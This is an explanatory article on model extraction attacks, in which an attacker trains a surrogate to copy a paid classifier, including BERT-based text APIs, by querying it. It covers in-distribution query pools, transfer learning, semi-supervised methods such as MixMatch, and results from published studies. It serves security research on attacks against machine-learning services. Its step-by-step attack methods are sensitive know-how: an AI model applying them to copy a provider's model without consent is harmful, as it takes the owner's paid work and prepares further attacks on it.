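# Model Extraction with In-Distribution Queries: Transfer, Semi-Supervised, Self-Supervised and Active Learning

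## What is model extraction, and what is an in-distribution query?

Model extraction, or model stealing, is an attack on a machine-learning model that outsiders can use but not inspect. The attacker sends inputs to the model, records its outputs and trains a second model to reproduce them. The idea developed around online services that charge for each prediction. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied several common kinds of model almost perfectly, including decision trees and neural networks, and carried out the attack on the live services of BigML and Amazon. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes per-query pricing as the typical way Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to trained models.

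Because queries cost money, much of the later research tries to make a good copy of the model with fewer of them. An attacker who already has inputs like those the model normally handles can use machine learning methods developed for training with little labelled data.

### The paid classifier and its copy

Imagine a company that sells a traffic-sign classifier. The company photographed signs, paid people to label the photographs, trained a neural network on them and put it online. A customer uploads a picture and, for a small fee, learns which sign it shows. This classifier is the *victim*. An attacker owns 50,000 unlabeled road photographs, the *pool*, and can afford 1,000 uploads, the *query budget*. The attacker trains a model, the *surrogate*, on the victim's answers.

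*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023), a study of attacks on commercial services, sets out the usual assumptions. The attacker does not know the victim's architecture, its training settings or the particular dataset it was trained on, and can learn about the victim only by querying it.

How much a query reveals depends on the form of the answer. A *hard label* gives only the top class, such as "30 km/h limit". A *soft label* gives a probability for every class, such as 0.70 for the 30 km/h limit, 0.25 for 50 km/h and 0.05 for 80 km/h. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) also lists forms in between, such as the top class with its score or the scores of the few most likely classes. Tramèr and colleagues found in 2016 that withholding the scores does not stop the attack.

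The simplest attack has three steps:

1. **Sample.** Draw $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at random from the pool, where $n$ is the query budget.
2. **Query.** Send each $x_i$ to the victim and record the answer $p_v(x_i)$, a list of probabilities over the $K$ classes. A hard label counts as probability 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest.
3. **Train.** Adjust the surrogate's parameters $\theta$ so that its own probabilities $p_s(x_i;\theta)$ come close to the recorded answers, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

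$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_v(x_i)_k \,\log p_s(x_i;\theta)_k .$$

Suppose the surrogate assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to the speed-limit sign above. Its loss against the soft label is about 0.87. The lowest possible loss is about 0.75, which it reaches only by matching the victim's three probabilities exactly. With a hard label, the inner sum reduces to one term, the negative logarithm of the surrogate's probability for the victim's chosen class, and training pushes that probability towards 1.

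Jagielski and colleagues call this attack *fully supervised extraction*, and it is the baseline for more sophisticated attacks. In the traffic-sign example, it doesn't use the 49,000 photographs that the attacker never sent, and it doesn't prioritize hard pictures over easy ones when choosing which to send.

### Distillation without the owner's consent

The training step comes from knowledge distillation, a technique for compressing models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to match the class probabilities, or soft labels, produced by a large one. They argued that even the probabilities of wrong classes carry information. For example, a large network might assign a picture of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller probability of being a carrot, and those ratios show how the network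 generalises. In their test on handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft labels.

Hinton and colleagues got that result by first softening the probabilities. A network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities proportional to $\exp(z_k/T)$, where $T$ is the *temperature*, normally 1. A higher temperature shifts probability from the top class to the others, so that the small ratios begin to affect the loss.

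An extraction attacker has less information than someone distilling their own model, who can see the raw scores and often has true labels to mix into the loss. The attacker has only the victim's answers, which may be wrong. However, they can still apply a temperature to returned probabilities. Raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the list to sum to 1 gives the probabilities the victim would have produced at temperature $T$, apart from rounding error. Jagielski and colleagues did this in one of their attacks, with $T = 1.5$.

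Soft labels should therefore help an attacker more than hard ones. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, cites several experiments in which they did. But Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, found no advantage when they attacked a victim trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Surrogates trained on soft labels classified 81.44% of test images correctly, compared with 81.55% for those trained on hard labels. For at least half of the images, the victim put over 0.99999 of its probability on a single class, so its soft labels were almost identical to hard labels.

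On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the surrogate also scored nearly the same with soft answers (47.34%) as with hard ones (47.01%). This result is weaker evidence that soft answers give an attacker no advantage, because the surrogate gained 4.7 percentage points when Ullah and Khojasteh had the victim answer at temperature 4. An attacker with the full probabilities could make that conversion without the victim's help. On CIFAR-10, softening brought no gain at any temperature they tried.

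### Two ways to score a copy

Write $v(x)$ and $s(x)$ for the top class that victim and surrogate give to an input $x$, and $y$ for the true class. Over $N$ test inputs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s(x_i)=y_i], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s(x_i)=v(x_i)],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Accuracy compares the surrogate with the truth, fidelity with the victim.

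Ten test photographs are enough to show the difference between the two. In the table, S stands for a stop sign, Y for a yield sign and L for a speed limit sign. The victim model misclassifies the last two photographs.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | S | S | S | Y | Y | Y | L | L | L | L | | |
| Victim | S | S | S | Y | Y | Y | L | L | S | Y | 80% | |
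| Surrogate A | S | S | S | Y | Y | Y | L | L | S | Y | 80% | 100% |
| Surrogate B | S | S | S | Y | Y | Y | L | L | L | L | 100% | 80% |
| Surrogate C | Y | S | S | L | Y | Y | L | L | L | L | 80% | 60% |

Surrogate A copies all of the victim's answers, including its mistakes. Surrogate B is a better classifier than the victim, which makes it a less faithful copy. Surrogate C has exactly the victim's accuracy but disagrees with it on four photographs out of ten, because it makes its errors on different photographs.

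If a surrogate has high fidelity, its accuracy must be close to the target's, because two models that disagree on a share $d$ of the inputs can differ in accuracy by at most $d$. Similar accuracy guarantees much less about fidelity. Two models that are each 80% accurate may agree on as few as 60% of inputs, as in the case of surrogate C.

In practice, accuracy and fidelity are often close. Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 surrogates were about 81% accurate and agreed with the victim on 83% of inputs. Liang and colleagues found a larger gap when they copied Amazon's service for reading emotions from faces. Of the face datasets they tried, KDEF, whose subjects were told to exaggerate their expressions, gave the highest fidelity and the lowest accuracy. Amazon's service uses eight emotion categories and the datasets use seven, which may account for part of the gap.

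A real attacker lacks the true labels needed to measure accuracy and must make further queries to measure fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers count any validation images labelled by the victim towards the query budget.

### What the attacker wants the copy for

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a working traffic-sign classifier without the expense of building one. Surrogate B would meet that goal, and the thief gains nothing from copying the victim's mistakes.

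An attacker doing reconnaissance uses the surrogate to prepare a further attack on the victim. That attack may use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. The attacker can work out the alterations on the surrogate, whose internals they can inspect, and then try them on the victim. The attack may instead be membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular record was in the victim's training data. Both attacks depend on the surrogate behaving like the victim, errors included, so this attacker wants fidelity and would choose surrogate A.

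*Functionally equivalent extraction* requires a surrogate that gives the same output as the victim on every possible input, including inputs that look nothing like a traffic sign. It is the strictest goal that queries alone can meet, because networks with different weights can compute the same function.

Training on a victim's answers is a poor way to reach that goal. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained surrogates on one victim's answers to Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, changing only the random elements of training. The surrogates agreed with the victim on 93.4% of the test images, and on only 93.7% when they shared its random starting point and data order. These figures are specific to Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy was about 90%, and surrogates have matched their victims more closely on easier tasks.

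A high fidelity score also doesn't show which inputs the surrogate and the target model disagree on. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) took a surrogate that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and made thousands of slight variants by randomly switching off parts of it. Some variants that still had high fidelity contradicted the reference model on 8 to 10% of people. Because the variants came from one surrogate and not from repeated attacks, these percentages are a rough guide to how much surrogates from separate attacks would differ.

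### From the victim's own photographs to invented ones

The attacker's inputs can be more or less similar to the victim's training data. The most similar inputs are the victim's own training images with the labels removed. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker these images in their experiments on small images, and so did Ullah and Khojasteh, whose attacker sent all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

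The next case is fresh in-distribution data, which here means new photographs from the same cameras and roads as the company's that the victim was not trained on. Baltz and colleagues created this case by splitting each dataset into 60% for training the victim, 20% for the attacker and 20% for testing.

Photographs of the same kinds of sign from another city or another camera are a little further from the training data. Oliynyk and colleagues call such inputs *problem-domain data*, meaning the same subject matter from a different distribution. Attacks on commercial services generally use this kind of data, since outsiders do not know what the provider trained on. Liang and colleagues, for example, sent public collections of faces to Amazon, Microsoft and others.

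*Out-of-distribution natural data* are real pictures of something else, such as photographs of dogs and kitchens sent to the traffic-sign classifier. The victim has to label each one as some sign, and its answers may still reveal something about the boundaries between its classes. Synthetic inputs, which a program generates without any real photographs, are at the far end of the scale. Liang and colleagues note that commercial platforms reject synthetic images of random noise. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, order attacks in a similar way and observe that attackers with task-specific data need fewer queries and can work with only hard labels.

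An *in-distribution query* is an input from the distribution behind the victim's training data, or from one very close to it. Published usage is looser, and Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) say in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that they follow it. Papers can also classify the same experiment differently. Dziedzic and colleagues classify the small-image attack of Jagielski and colleagues under "problem domain" data, while Oliynyk and colleagues classify it under "original" data, a category that includes both the victim's own training images and unseen images from the same source. More than a dozen of the 47 papers in Oliynyk and colleagues' review fall into that category.

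This distinction matters when interpreting results because a network is usually almost perfect on the images it was trained on, so its answers to them are close to the true labels. On new images, it makes its usual errors. An attacker who holds the victim's own training images therefore gets more accurate labels than most real attackers could expect, as well as a query pool that exactly matches the victim's data. Shafran and colleagues go further, arguing that an attacker with any in-distribution data is merely using the victim as a labelling service.

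Three public datasets supply most of the evidence on attacks of this kind:

- **CIFAR-10** has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles; 38 of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed use it.
- **SVHN**, short for Street View House Numbers, has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images of digits, also 32 by 32 pixels and in ten classes.
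- **ImageNet** has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks commonly process at 224 by 224 pixels.

### Four substitutes for a query

An attacker who has a realistic pool can improve on the baseline by replacing some of the queries with something else.

In *transfer learning*, the surrogate starts as a network already trained on other data, such as ImageNet, and the attacker uses the victim's answers only to adapt it to traffic signs.

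*Semi-supervised learning* uses unlabelled data in place of more answers. The surrogate trains on both the 1,000 answered photographs and the 49,000 unanswered ones, using its own predictions as labels for the unanswered ones.

*Self-supervised learning* instead uses features learned from unlabelled data. In the scheme from *Improving Low-Budget Semi-Supervised Approaches for Model Extraction Attacks*, a thesis on low-cost extraction, the attacker first trains a network on the whole pool without labels, then queries the target model with part of the pool.

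In *active learning*, the attacker picks the inputs whose answers should improve the surrogate most. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats all model extraction as an active learning problem, with the victim as the teacher.

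## How much does starting from a pretrained model save?

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn the pixels into *features*, a list of numbers representing things like edges, textures and shapes. The final layer combines the features into a score for each class. The earlier layers make up most of the model, and the features they learn for one task are often useful for another.

Transfer learning takes advantage of this. The attacker downloads a *pretrained* network, such as one trained on ImageNet, and replaces its final layer with a new one for the victim's classes. The attacker then uses the 1,000 paid answers about traffic signs only to learn how the existing features relate to the signs. An attacker who trains *from scratch*, starting with random parameters, must also learn the features from the same 1,000 answers.

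### One layer or the whole network

Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of an input $x$. The surrogate's probabilities are

$$p_s(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W\phi(x) + b\big),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the new final layer, and softmax turns its scores into probabilities.

In *linear probing*, the attacker keeps $\phi$ exactly as downloaded and trains only $W$ and $b$. ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, produces 2,048 features. For ten classes, the new layer needs a weight for every pair of feature and class, and a bias for every class:

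$$2{,}048 \times 10 + 10 = 20{,}490 \text{ parameters.}$$

ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters with its original final layer for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 23.5 million with the ten-class layer. Linear probing therefore trains less than a thousandth of the network. In *fine-tuning*, the attacker trains all 23.5 million parameters, starting from the downloaded values.

These parameter counts are only a rough guide to how many labels each option needs. Even the small layer has twenty times as many parameters as the attacker has answers, but linear probing still works when the fixed features already separate the classes well, because many settings of the weights then give good predictions. Fine-tuning can also succeed with a thousand answers, because its parameters start from values that suit photographs and may need to change only a little. It can adapt the features to a new kind of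 image, but when answers are few it is also more likely than linear probing to memorise the answers.

### Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets

Two early attacks on deep image classifiers relied on pretrained surrogates. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) copied classifiers of facial expressions, everyday objects and crosswalks in satellite images. The victims and surrogates all used VGG-16, a 16-layer network. The face networks started from a model pretrained to recognise faces, and the others from one pretrained on ImageNet.

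The attacker sent about 3.4 million photographs, mostly from ImageNet and unrelated to the victim's task, and received only hard labels. The surrogates were 83.0% accurate on facial expressions, 94.0% on objects and 95.0% on crosswalks, compared with 88.7%, 95.3% and 95.8% for the victims. Correia-Silva and colleagues also tried smaller sets of images related to the victim's task. For facial expressions, 65,660 images of faces, many of them altered copies of others, produced a surrogate with 83.4% accuracy, slightly better than the one trained with about fifty times as many unrelated photographs.

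Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, used far fewer queries against victims with more classes. Their four victims recognised 256 kinds of object, 200 species of bird, 67 kinds of indoor scene and five grades of diabetic eye disease. In the main experiments, victim and surrogate both started from a 34-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. Surrogates trained on their victims' soft labels for 60,000 random ImageNet photographs reached 82% to 96% of the victims' accuracy. For example, the bird surrogate was 68.0% accurate, compared with 76.5% for its victim.

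In-distribution queries were more efficient. When Orekondy and colleagues queried the bird classifier with its own training images, about 6,000 queries were enough to reach 70.3% accuracy. They also tried using the victim's outputs to learn which ImageNet categories to draw queries from next. At 60,000 queries, this raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points on three victims and lowered it by 3.1 points on the eye-disease classifier.

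Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs and added two victim models. The surrogates reached 97% of the victim's accuracy on traffic signs and 93% on CIFAR-10. On eye disease they reached only 75%, a lower share than in the original experiment. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), Atli and colleagues found that the attack still worked when the two models had different architectures, provided both were pretrained. Knockoff Nets is still used as a standard attack. For example, Baltz and colleagues chose it as one of their two extraction methods in 2026.

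These results don't show how much pretraining contributed to the success, because all the surrogates were pretrained. The first good evidence came from work on text models.

### Copying classifiers built on BERT

BERT is a language network that Google pretrained on a large body of text by having it fill in missing words. Developers fine-tune it for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues attacked such classifiers with surrogates that also started from BERT.

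The victim classified sentiment with 93.1% accuracy. With 67,349 queries, as many as the victim had training examples, the surrogate reached 91.4% at an estimated cost of $62. With a tenth of the queries, it still reached 89.6%. Both results used queries based on Wikipedia sentences. With 67,349 queries made of random strings of words, the surrogate reached 90.1%. The gap was wider on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the surrogate reached 77.8% after 392,702 queries, compared with 85.8% for the victim.

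To see what pretraining contributed, Krishna and colleagues trained QANet, a smaller network without BERT's pretraining, on a question-answering task. They report F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

| Training inputs | Source of the answers | BERT | QANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions | True answers | 90.6 | 79.6 |
| Real questions | Victim | not reported | 79.5 |
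| Wikipedia text with nonsense questions | Victim | 86.1 | 58.9 |

BERT's lead over QANet was 11 points on real questions and 27 points on nonsense ones. Pretraining therefore seems to help an attacker with in-distribution inputs less than one with poor queries. BERT is also a much larger network, though, so its lead may not be due to pretraining alone. QANet also used pretrained word vectors, and without them its score on real questions with the victim's answers fell from 79.5 to 70.3.

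The attacker doesn't need to start from the same model as the victim. With a victim built on BERT, surrogates based on XLNet, a stronger language network, scored 89.2 using the nonsense questions, 3.1 points higher than surrogates based on BERT. Most of that advantage may reflect a better public model, since XLNet also beat BERT by 2.2 points when both were trained on real questions with true answers.

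### Pairing pretrained models with models trained from scratch

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) varied pretraining in both the victim and the surrogate. The three victims, all trained on CIFAR-10, were a SimpleNet (about 5 million parameters) and a ResNet-34 (about 21 million) trained from scratch, and a second ResNet-34 that started from ImageNet pretraining. The surrogates were a SimpleNet trained from scratch and two pretrained ResNets. The attacker queried the victims with CIFAR-10 training images and received hard labels. The table gives fidelity on the test images after 1,000 and 45,000 queries.

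| Surrogate | SimpleNet victim, from scratch | ResNet-34 victim, from scratch | ResNet-34 victim, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 50.4% → 90.6% | 51.0% → 91.4% | 48.2% → 90.3% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 81.3% → 91.7% | 82.5% → 93.4% | 82.7% → 95.4% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 80.0% → 92.0% | 78.7% → 93.5% | 81.8% → 96.8% |

Pretraining helps an attacker most when the query budget is small. With 1,000 queries, the pretrained ResNet-18 agreed with each victim on more than 81% of images. The SimpleNet surrogate needed between 10,000 and 20,000 queries to match that, so starting from the pretrained model saved at least 90% of the queries. By 45,000 queries, the ResNet-18's lead had shrunk to between one and five percentage points.

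Architecture may explain some of this lead, because Oliynyk and colleagues didn't train a ResNet surrogate from scratch. But when the victim models were trained from scratch on all of CIFAR-10, SimpleNet reached 91.8% accuracy and ResNet-34 reached 93.6%. A difference that small is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap at 1,000 queries, although architecture could matter more when labels are scarce.

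Oliynyk and colleagues also tested whether a surrogate trained from scratch copies a pretrained victim less faithfully. With CIFAR-10 queries, the SimpleNet surrogate's fidelity was about one point lower against the pretrained ResNet-34 than against the one trained from scratch. The difference grew to 17 points (51.0% compared with 68.3%) when the attacker used 45,000 synthetic pictures from an image generator. They conclude that attackers benefit from training the surrogate the same way as the victim, whether from scratch or from a pretrained model.

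The 17-point drop is weak support for that advice. It hardly applies to in-distribution queries, and the synthetic pictures may partly explain it. When the pretrained ResNet-18 was trained on the same pictures, it too was less faithful to the pretrained victim, by about three points at 45,000 queries and seven at 20,000. The pretrained surrogates were also better copies of both victims trained from scratch, so an attacker who gave up pretraining, as advised, would probably do worse.

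### When the pretraining data overlap with the victim's

A pretrained surrogate may have an unfair advantage if its pretraining data include the victim's training data. If our attacker downloaded a network trained on the sign company's own photographs, the surrogate would do well partly because it had already trained on the victim's data. Comparing it with a surrogate trained from scratch would then exaggerate how much general-purpose features help. Oliynyk and colleagues point out this problem in an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, in which surrogates did much worse without pretrained weights. They avoid it in their own experiments by using surrogates pretrained on ImageNet against victims trained on CIFAR-10, a separate dataset.

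A looser kind of overlap remains, because ImageNet also contains many labelled photographs of animals and vehicles. Orekondy and colleagues measured the share of each victim's classes that appear among ImageNet's. It was 42% for general objects, where the surrogate reached 96% of its victim's accuracy. The corresponding figures were 15% and 89% for indoor scenes, 1% and 89% for birds, and zero and 82% for eye disease. Success roughly followed the overlap, but these tasks also differ in other ways. Overlap in subject matter may help the attacker, but it isn't necessary for a good copy, since Atli and colleagues' traffic-sign surrogate reached 97% with no shared classes.

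Published attacks are hard to compare on this point. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed attacks on image classifiers and found that researchers often don't report whether the surrogate was pretrained. Two attacks with the same query budget may therefore have had very different starting points.

### Are victims built on foundation models easier to copy?

Companies increasingly build classifiers on *foundation models*, large networks pretrained on broad data for others to adapt. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025) tested whether this makes the classifiers easier to copy. It compared four ResNets, which are convolutional networks, with three vision transformers (ViTs), a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The surrogate was ViT-L, the largest of these transformers, with only its final layer trained. It received hard labels within a query budget of 5,000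 ImageNet photographs.

The victims came in two versions, one with only the final layer trained and one with every layer fine-tuned. The table gives the surrogate's fidelity to some of them, with the final-layer version first. Indoor-67 (indoor scenes) and Caltech-256 (general objects) are datasets used in Knockoff Nets.

| Victim | CIFAR-10 | Indoor-67 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 77.9% / 94.0% | 39.6% / 41.4% | 52.4% / 52.8% |
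| ResNet-101 | 75.4% / 93.1% | 36.7% / 49.5% | 56.8% / 61.7% |
| ViT-S | 82.3% / 94.0% | 49.7% / 56.0% | 54.2% / 62.3% |
| ViT-B | 91.1% / 91.1% | 46.8% / 54.0% | 54.7% / 57.0% |
| ViT-L | 94.3% / not tested | 60.5% / not tested | 62.9% / not tested |

When only the victim's final layer was trained, the transformers were generally easier to copy than the ResNets, especially ViT-L. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate agreed with ViT-L on 94.3% of images and with ResNet-18, the smallest victim, on 73.2%. Fully fine-tuning the victims removed most of the difference on CIFAR-10, and on Caltech-256 the surrogate matched ResNet-101 more closely than it matched ViT-B. Indoor-67 was the only dataset where every transformer remained easier to copy than every ResNet.

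Raj and Varma attribute this to a foundation model's features, which separate the classes before anyone trains the model on the task. In their plots of CIFAR-10 images, the larger transformers' features already formed distinct clusters, while the ResNets' clusters were much less distinct. The final layer then adds little, so an attacker with an equally good public model can reproduce it easily.

The mathematics supports part of this. If victim and surrogate use identical fixed features, only the final layer is unknown, and for any two classes $j$ and $k$

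$$\log\frac{p_v(x)_k}{p_v(x)_j} = (w_k - w_j)\cdot\phi(x) + (b_k - b_j),$$

where $w_k$ is the row of $W$ for class $k$. Each exact soft label gives one linear equation for every pair of classes. With 2,048 features there are 2,049 unknowns per pair, so 2,049 suitable queries would determine the victim's behaviour on every input. Hard labels don't allow this calculation, and Raj and Varma's attacker had to train the layer in the usual way.

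Sharing the victim's features isn't enough under those conditions. In another test, the victim and surrogate had the same architecture, and only the final layer of each was trained. Fidelity on CIFAR-10 was 94.7% for ViT-L but only 65.5% for ResNet-50, which suggests that the quality of the features also matters. It is less clear that the transformer design is responsible, because the transformers were pretrained on 14 million images and the ResNets on 1.2 million. The transformers were also usually more accurate victims, and more accurate victims are easier to match.

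Starting from a stronger public model often helped the attacker, whatever model the victim used. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a surrogate based on CLIP, a foundation model trained on images and their captions, reached 77.1% fidelity, compared with 64.5% for a ResNet-34 surrogate. On the other two datasets, however, the ResNet-34 surrogate matched or beat the transformers against some of the smaller victims.

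### Did the victim leak, or was the public model good?

One of Raj and Varma's surrogates was 88.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, although the victim that labelled its queries, a ResNet-34, was only 82.0% accurate. The extra seven points most likely come from the public pretrained model's better features, since the victim's answers alone can hardly account for them.

To separate the two contributions, a researcher can train the same pretrained model on the same inputs with true labels instead of the victim's answers. If this control scores as well as the surrogate, the attacker could have got the same result by paying people to label the images. Several of the studies above include this comparison, though it is not always presented as a control.

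| Task | True labels | Victim's labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 82.5% | 83.4% | +0.9 |
| Objects, nine classes | 82.1% | 90.0% | +7.9 |
| Crosswalks | 92.8% | 94.9% | +2.1 |
| Caltech-256 | 78.8% | 82.6% | +3.8 |
| Birds | 76.5% | 70.3% | −6.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 74.9% | 74.4% | −0.5 |
| Eye disease | 58.1% | 54.3% | −3.8 |

The results for expressions, objects and crosswalks are from Correia-Silva and colleagues, who included the true-label model as an alternative to stealing that needs no queries. It reached between 86% and 97% of the victim's accuracy. They argue that the victim's predictions, including its mistakes, are more useful for copying than correct labels. The large gain on objects may have another cause, since the attacker's photographs came from a different dataset than the test images, and the attacker's model may have learned from the victim's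 answers how the victim's dataset divides the classes.

In the other four comparisons, from Orekondy and colleagues, the true-label model is the victim itself, which started from the same pretrained network as the surrogate and learned from the same images. Training on the victim's soft labels worked better than training on the true labels for Caltech-256 and worse for the other three tasks. Krishna and colleagues also found no advantage in the victim's labels when they tested QANet, which scored 79.6 with true answers and 79.5 with the victim's.

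*Attackers Can Do Better* doesn't include a control trained on true labels, but its results suggest the same conclusion. After 45,000 queries, the pretrained ResNet-34 surrogate was 96.3% to 96.7% accurate whichever victim supplied the labels, even though the victims' accuracy ranged from 91.8% to 97.1%. Its fidelity to each victim was within 0.3 points of that victim's accuracy. A perfect classifier that had never queried the victim would show nearly the same pattern, because it would agree with the victim exactly where the victim was right.

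The victim's mistakes are a better test of copying. From the figures in the study, the ResNet-34 surrogate repeated 51% of the pretrained ResNet-34 victim's errors on test images and 21% of the errors of the victim trained from scratch. This doesn't prove that the surrogate learned the errors from the victim's answers, since two networks with the same starting point may misclassify the same images anyway. A control would have to measure how often the model trained on true labels makes the victim's mistakes, and none of these studies reports that.

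There is no such control for out-of-distribution queries, because a photograph of a kitchen has no true label as a bird. Success with them is therefore stronger evidence of a leak than success with in-distribution queries, whose true labels the attacker might have got from someone else. Only about 1% of the species in Orekondy and colleagues' bird task are ImageNet classes, so the surrogate must have learned from the victim how to tell most of them apart.

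## How can unlabelled data replace queries?

Semi-supervised learning also trains the surrogate on the 49,000 road photographs that the attacker can't afford to send to the victim. If the surrogate can learn from these photographs some of what it would have learned from more of the victim's answers, the attacker needs to buy fewer answers.

### Why unlabelled photographs are informative

A large collection of unlabelled photographs shows where the boundary between two classes is unlikely to lie. Photographs of stop signs resemble each other more than they resemble photographs of yield signs. If each photograph is a point in space, the points form clusters with few points between them. Semi-supervised methods assume that nearby inputs share a class, so the boundaries should run through the sparse regions between clusters. The surrogate can then learn each cluster's class from a few labels.

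*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with "two moons", a toy problem in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. A network trained on a handful of labelled points draws a boundary that doesn't follow the crescents' shape. A good semi-supervised method uses the unlabelled points, which show that shape, to move the boundary into the gap between the crescents.

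The second assumption is that small changes to an image don't change its label. A stop sign is still a stop sign after the attacker shifts the photograph by a few pixels, so the surrogate should make the same prediction for both versions, even if the photograph is unlabelled. Training a model to do this is called *consistency regularisation*. It also helps satisfy the first assumption, as Zhai, Oliver and colleagues (2019) point out in *S4L*. If a boundary ran through a dense cluster, small changes would move many images across it and change their predictions, so training for consistency pushes the boundary out of the cluster.

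The task determines which changes are harmless. Mirroring a photo of a cat doesn't change its label, but mirroring a "turn left" sign changes its meaning to "turn right". So an attacker needs to know something about the victim's task before choosing the changes.

### MixMatch, step by step

Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *MixMatch*, combined several earlier semi-supervised techniques into one method. MixMatch trains the network on small batches that contain equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled images. In an extraction attack, the labelled images are the ones the victim has answered. Each batch goes through five steps:

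1. **Augment.** Make one randomly altered copy of each labelled image and $M$ altered copies $\hat u_1, \dots, \hat u_M$ of each unlabelled image $u$. Berthelot and colleagues used random flips and crops, with $M = 2$.
2. **Average the guesses.** Run the current surrogate on the altered copies of $u$ and average its predictions:

$$\bar q = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_s(\hat u_m;\theta).$$

3. **Sharpen.** Raise each averaged probability to the power $1/T$ and rescale, with temperature $T = 0.5$:

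$$q_k = \frac{\bar q_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bar q_j^{\,1/T}}.$$

4. **Mix.** Pair each image $x_1$ with another image $x_2$ drawn at random from the whole batch, labelled or not. Blend the two images and their labels $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the same proportion:

$$x' = \lambda' x_1 + (1-\lambda')x_2, \qquad p' = \lambda' p_1 + (1-\lambda')p_2.$$

5. **Add the losses.** Compute one loss on the blended labelled images $\mathcal{X}'$ and another on the blended unlabelled images $\mathcal{U}'$, and minimise their weighted sum:

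$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}'|}\sum_{(x,p)\in\mathcal{X}'} H\big(p,\,p_s(x;\theta)\big) \;+\; \lambda_U\,\frac{1}{K|\mathcal{U}'|}\sum_{(u,q)\in\mathcal{U}'} \big\|q - p_s(u;\theta)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy from the baseline attack, $K$ is the number of classes and $\lambda_U$ is the weight of the unlabelled images.

Suppose the classes are stop, yield and speed limit, and the surrogate's guesses for two altered copies of a photograph that the victim hasn't labelled are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Their average is (0.55, 0.35, 0.10). A temperature of 0.5 means squaring each number, which gives 0.3025, 0.1225 and 0.0100. Dividing these by their sum, 0.435, gives a sharpened guess of about (0.70, 0.28, 0.02). If step 4 then blends 90% of this photograph with 10% of one that the victim labelled "yield", the training target is about (0.63, 0.35, 0.02).

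Averaging makes the guess steadier and enforces consistency between the copies. Sharpening pushes the surrogate towards confident predictions, which again moves the boundary away from the clusters. Mixing makes predictions change gradually between images, so the surrogate is less likely to memorise the few real labels. The proportion $\lambda'$ is random but never below one half, so each blend stays closer to its first image and counts towards that image's loss.

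The surrogate could train on its own wrong guesses. MixMatch reduces this risk in two ways. It uses squared error on unlabelled images, which has an upper limit, unlike cross-entropy, so a badly wrong guess does limited damage. It also increases the weight $\lambda_U$ gradually over the first 16,000 training steps, while the guesses are still improving.

Berthelot and colleagues removed the components one at a time on CIFAR-10. With 250 true labels, the complete method had an error rate of 11.8%. The error rose to 17.1% with one altered copy instead of two, 27.8% without sharpening and 39.1% without mixing. With 4,000 labels, none of these changes added more than five percentage points to the error rate.

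### 250 queries against 4,000

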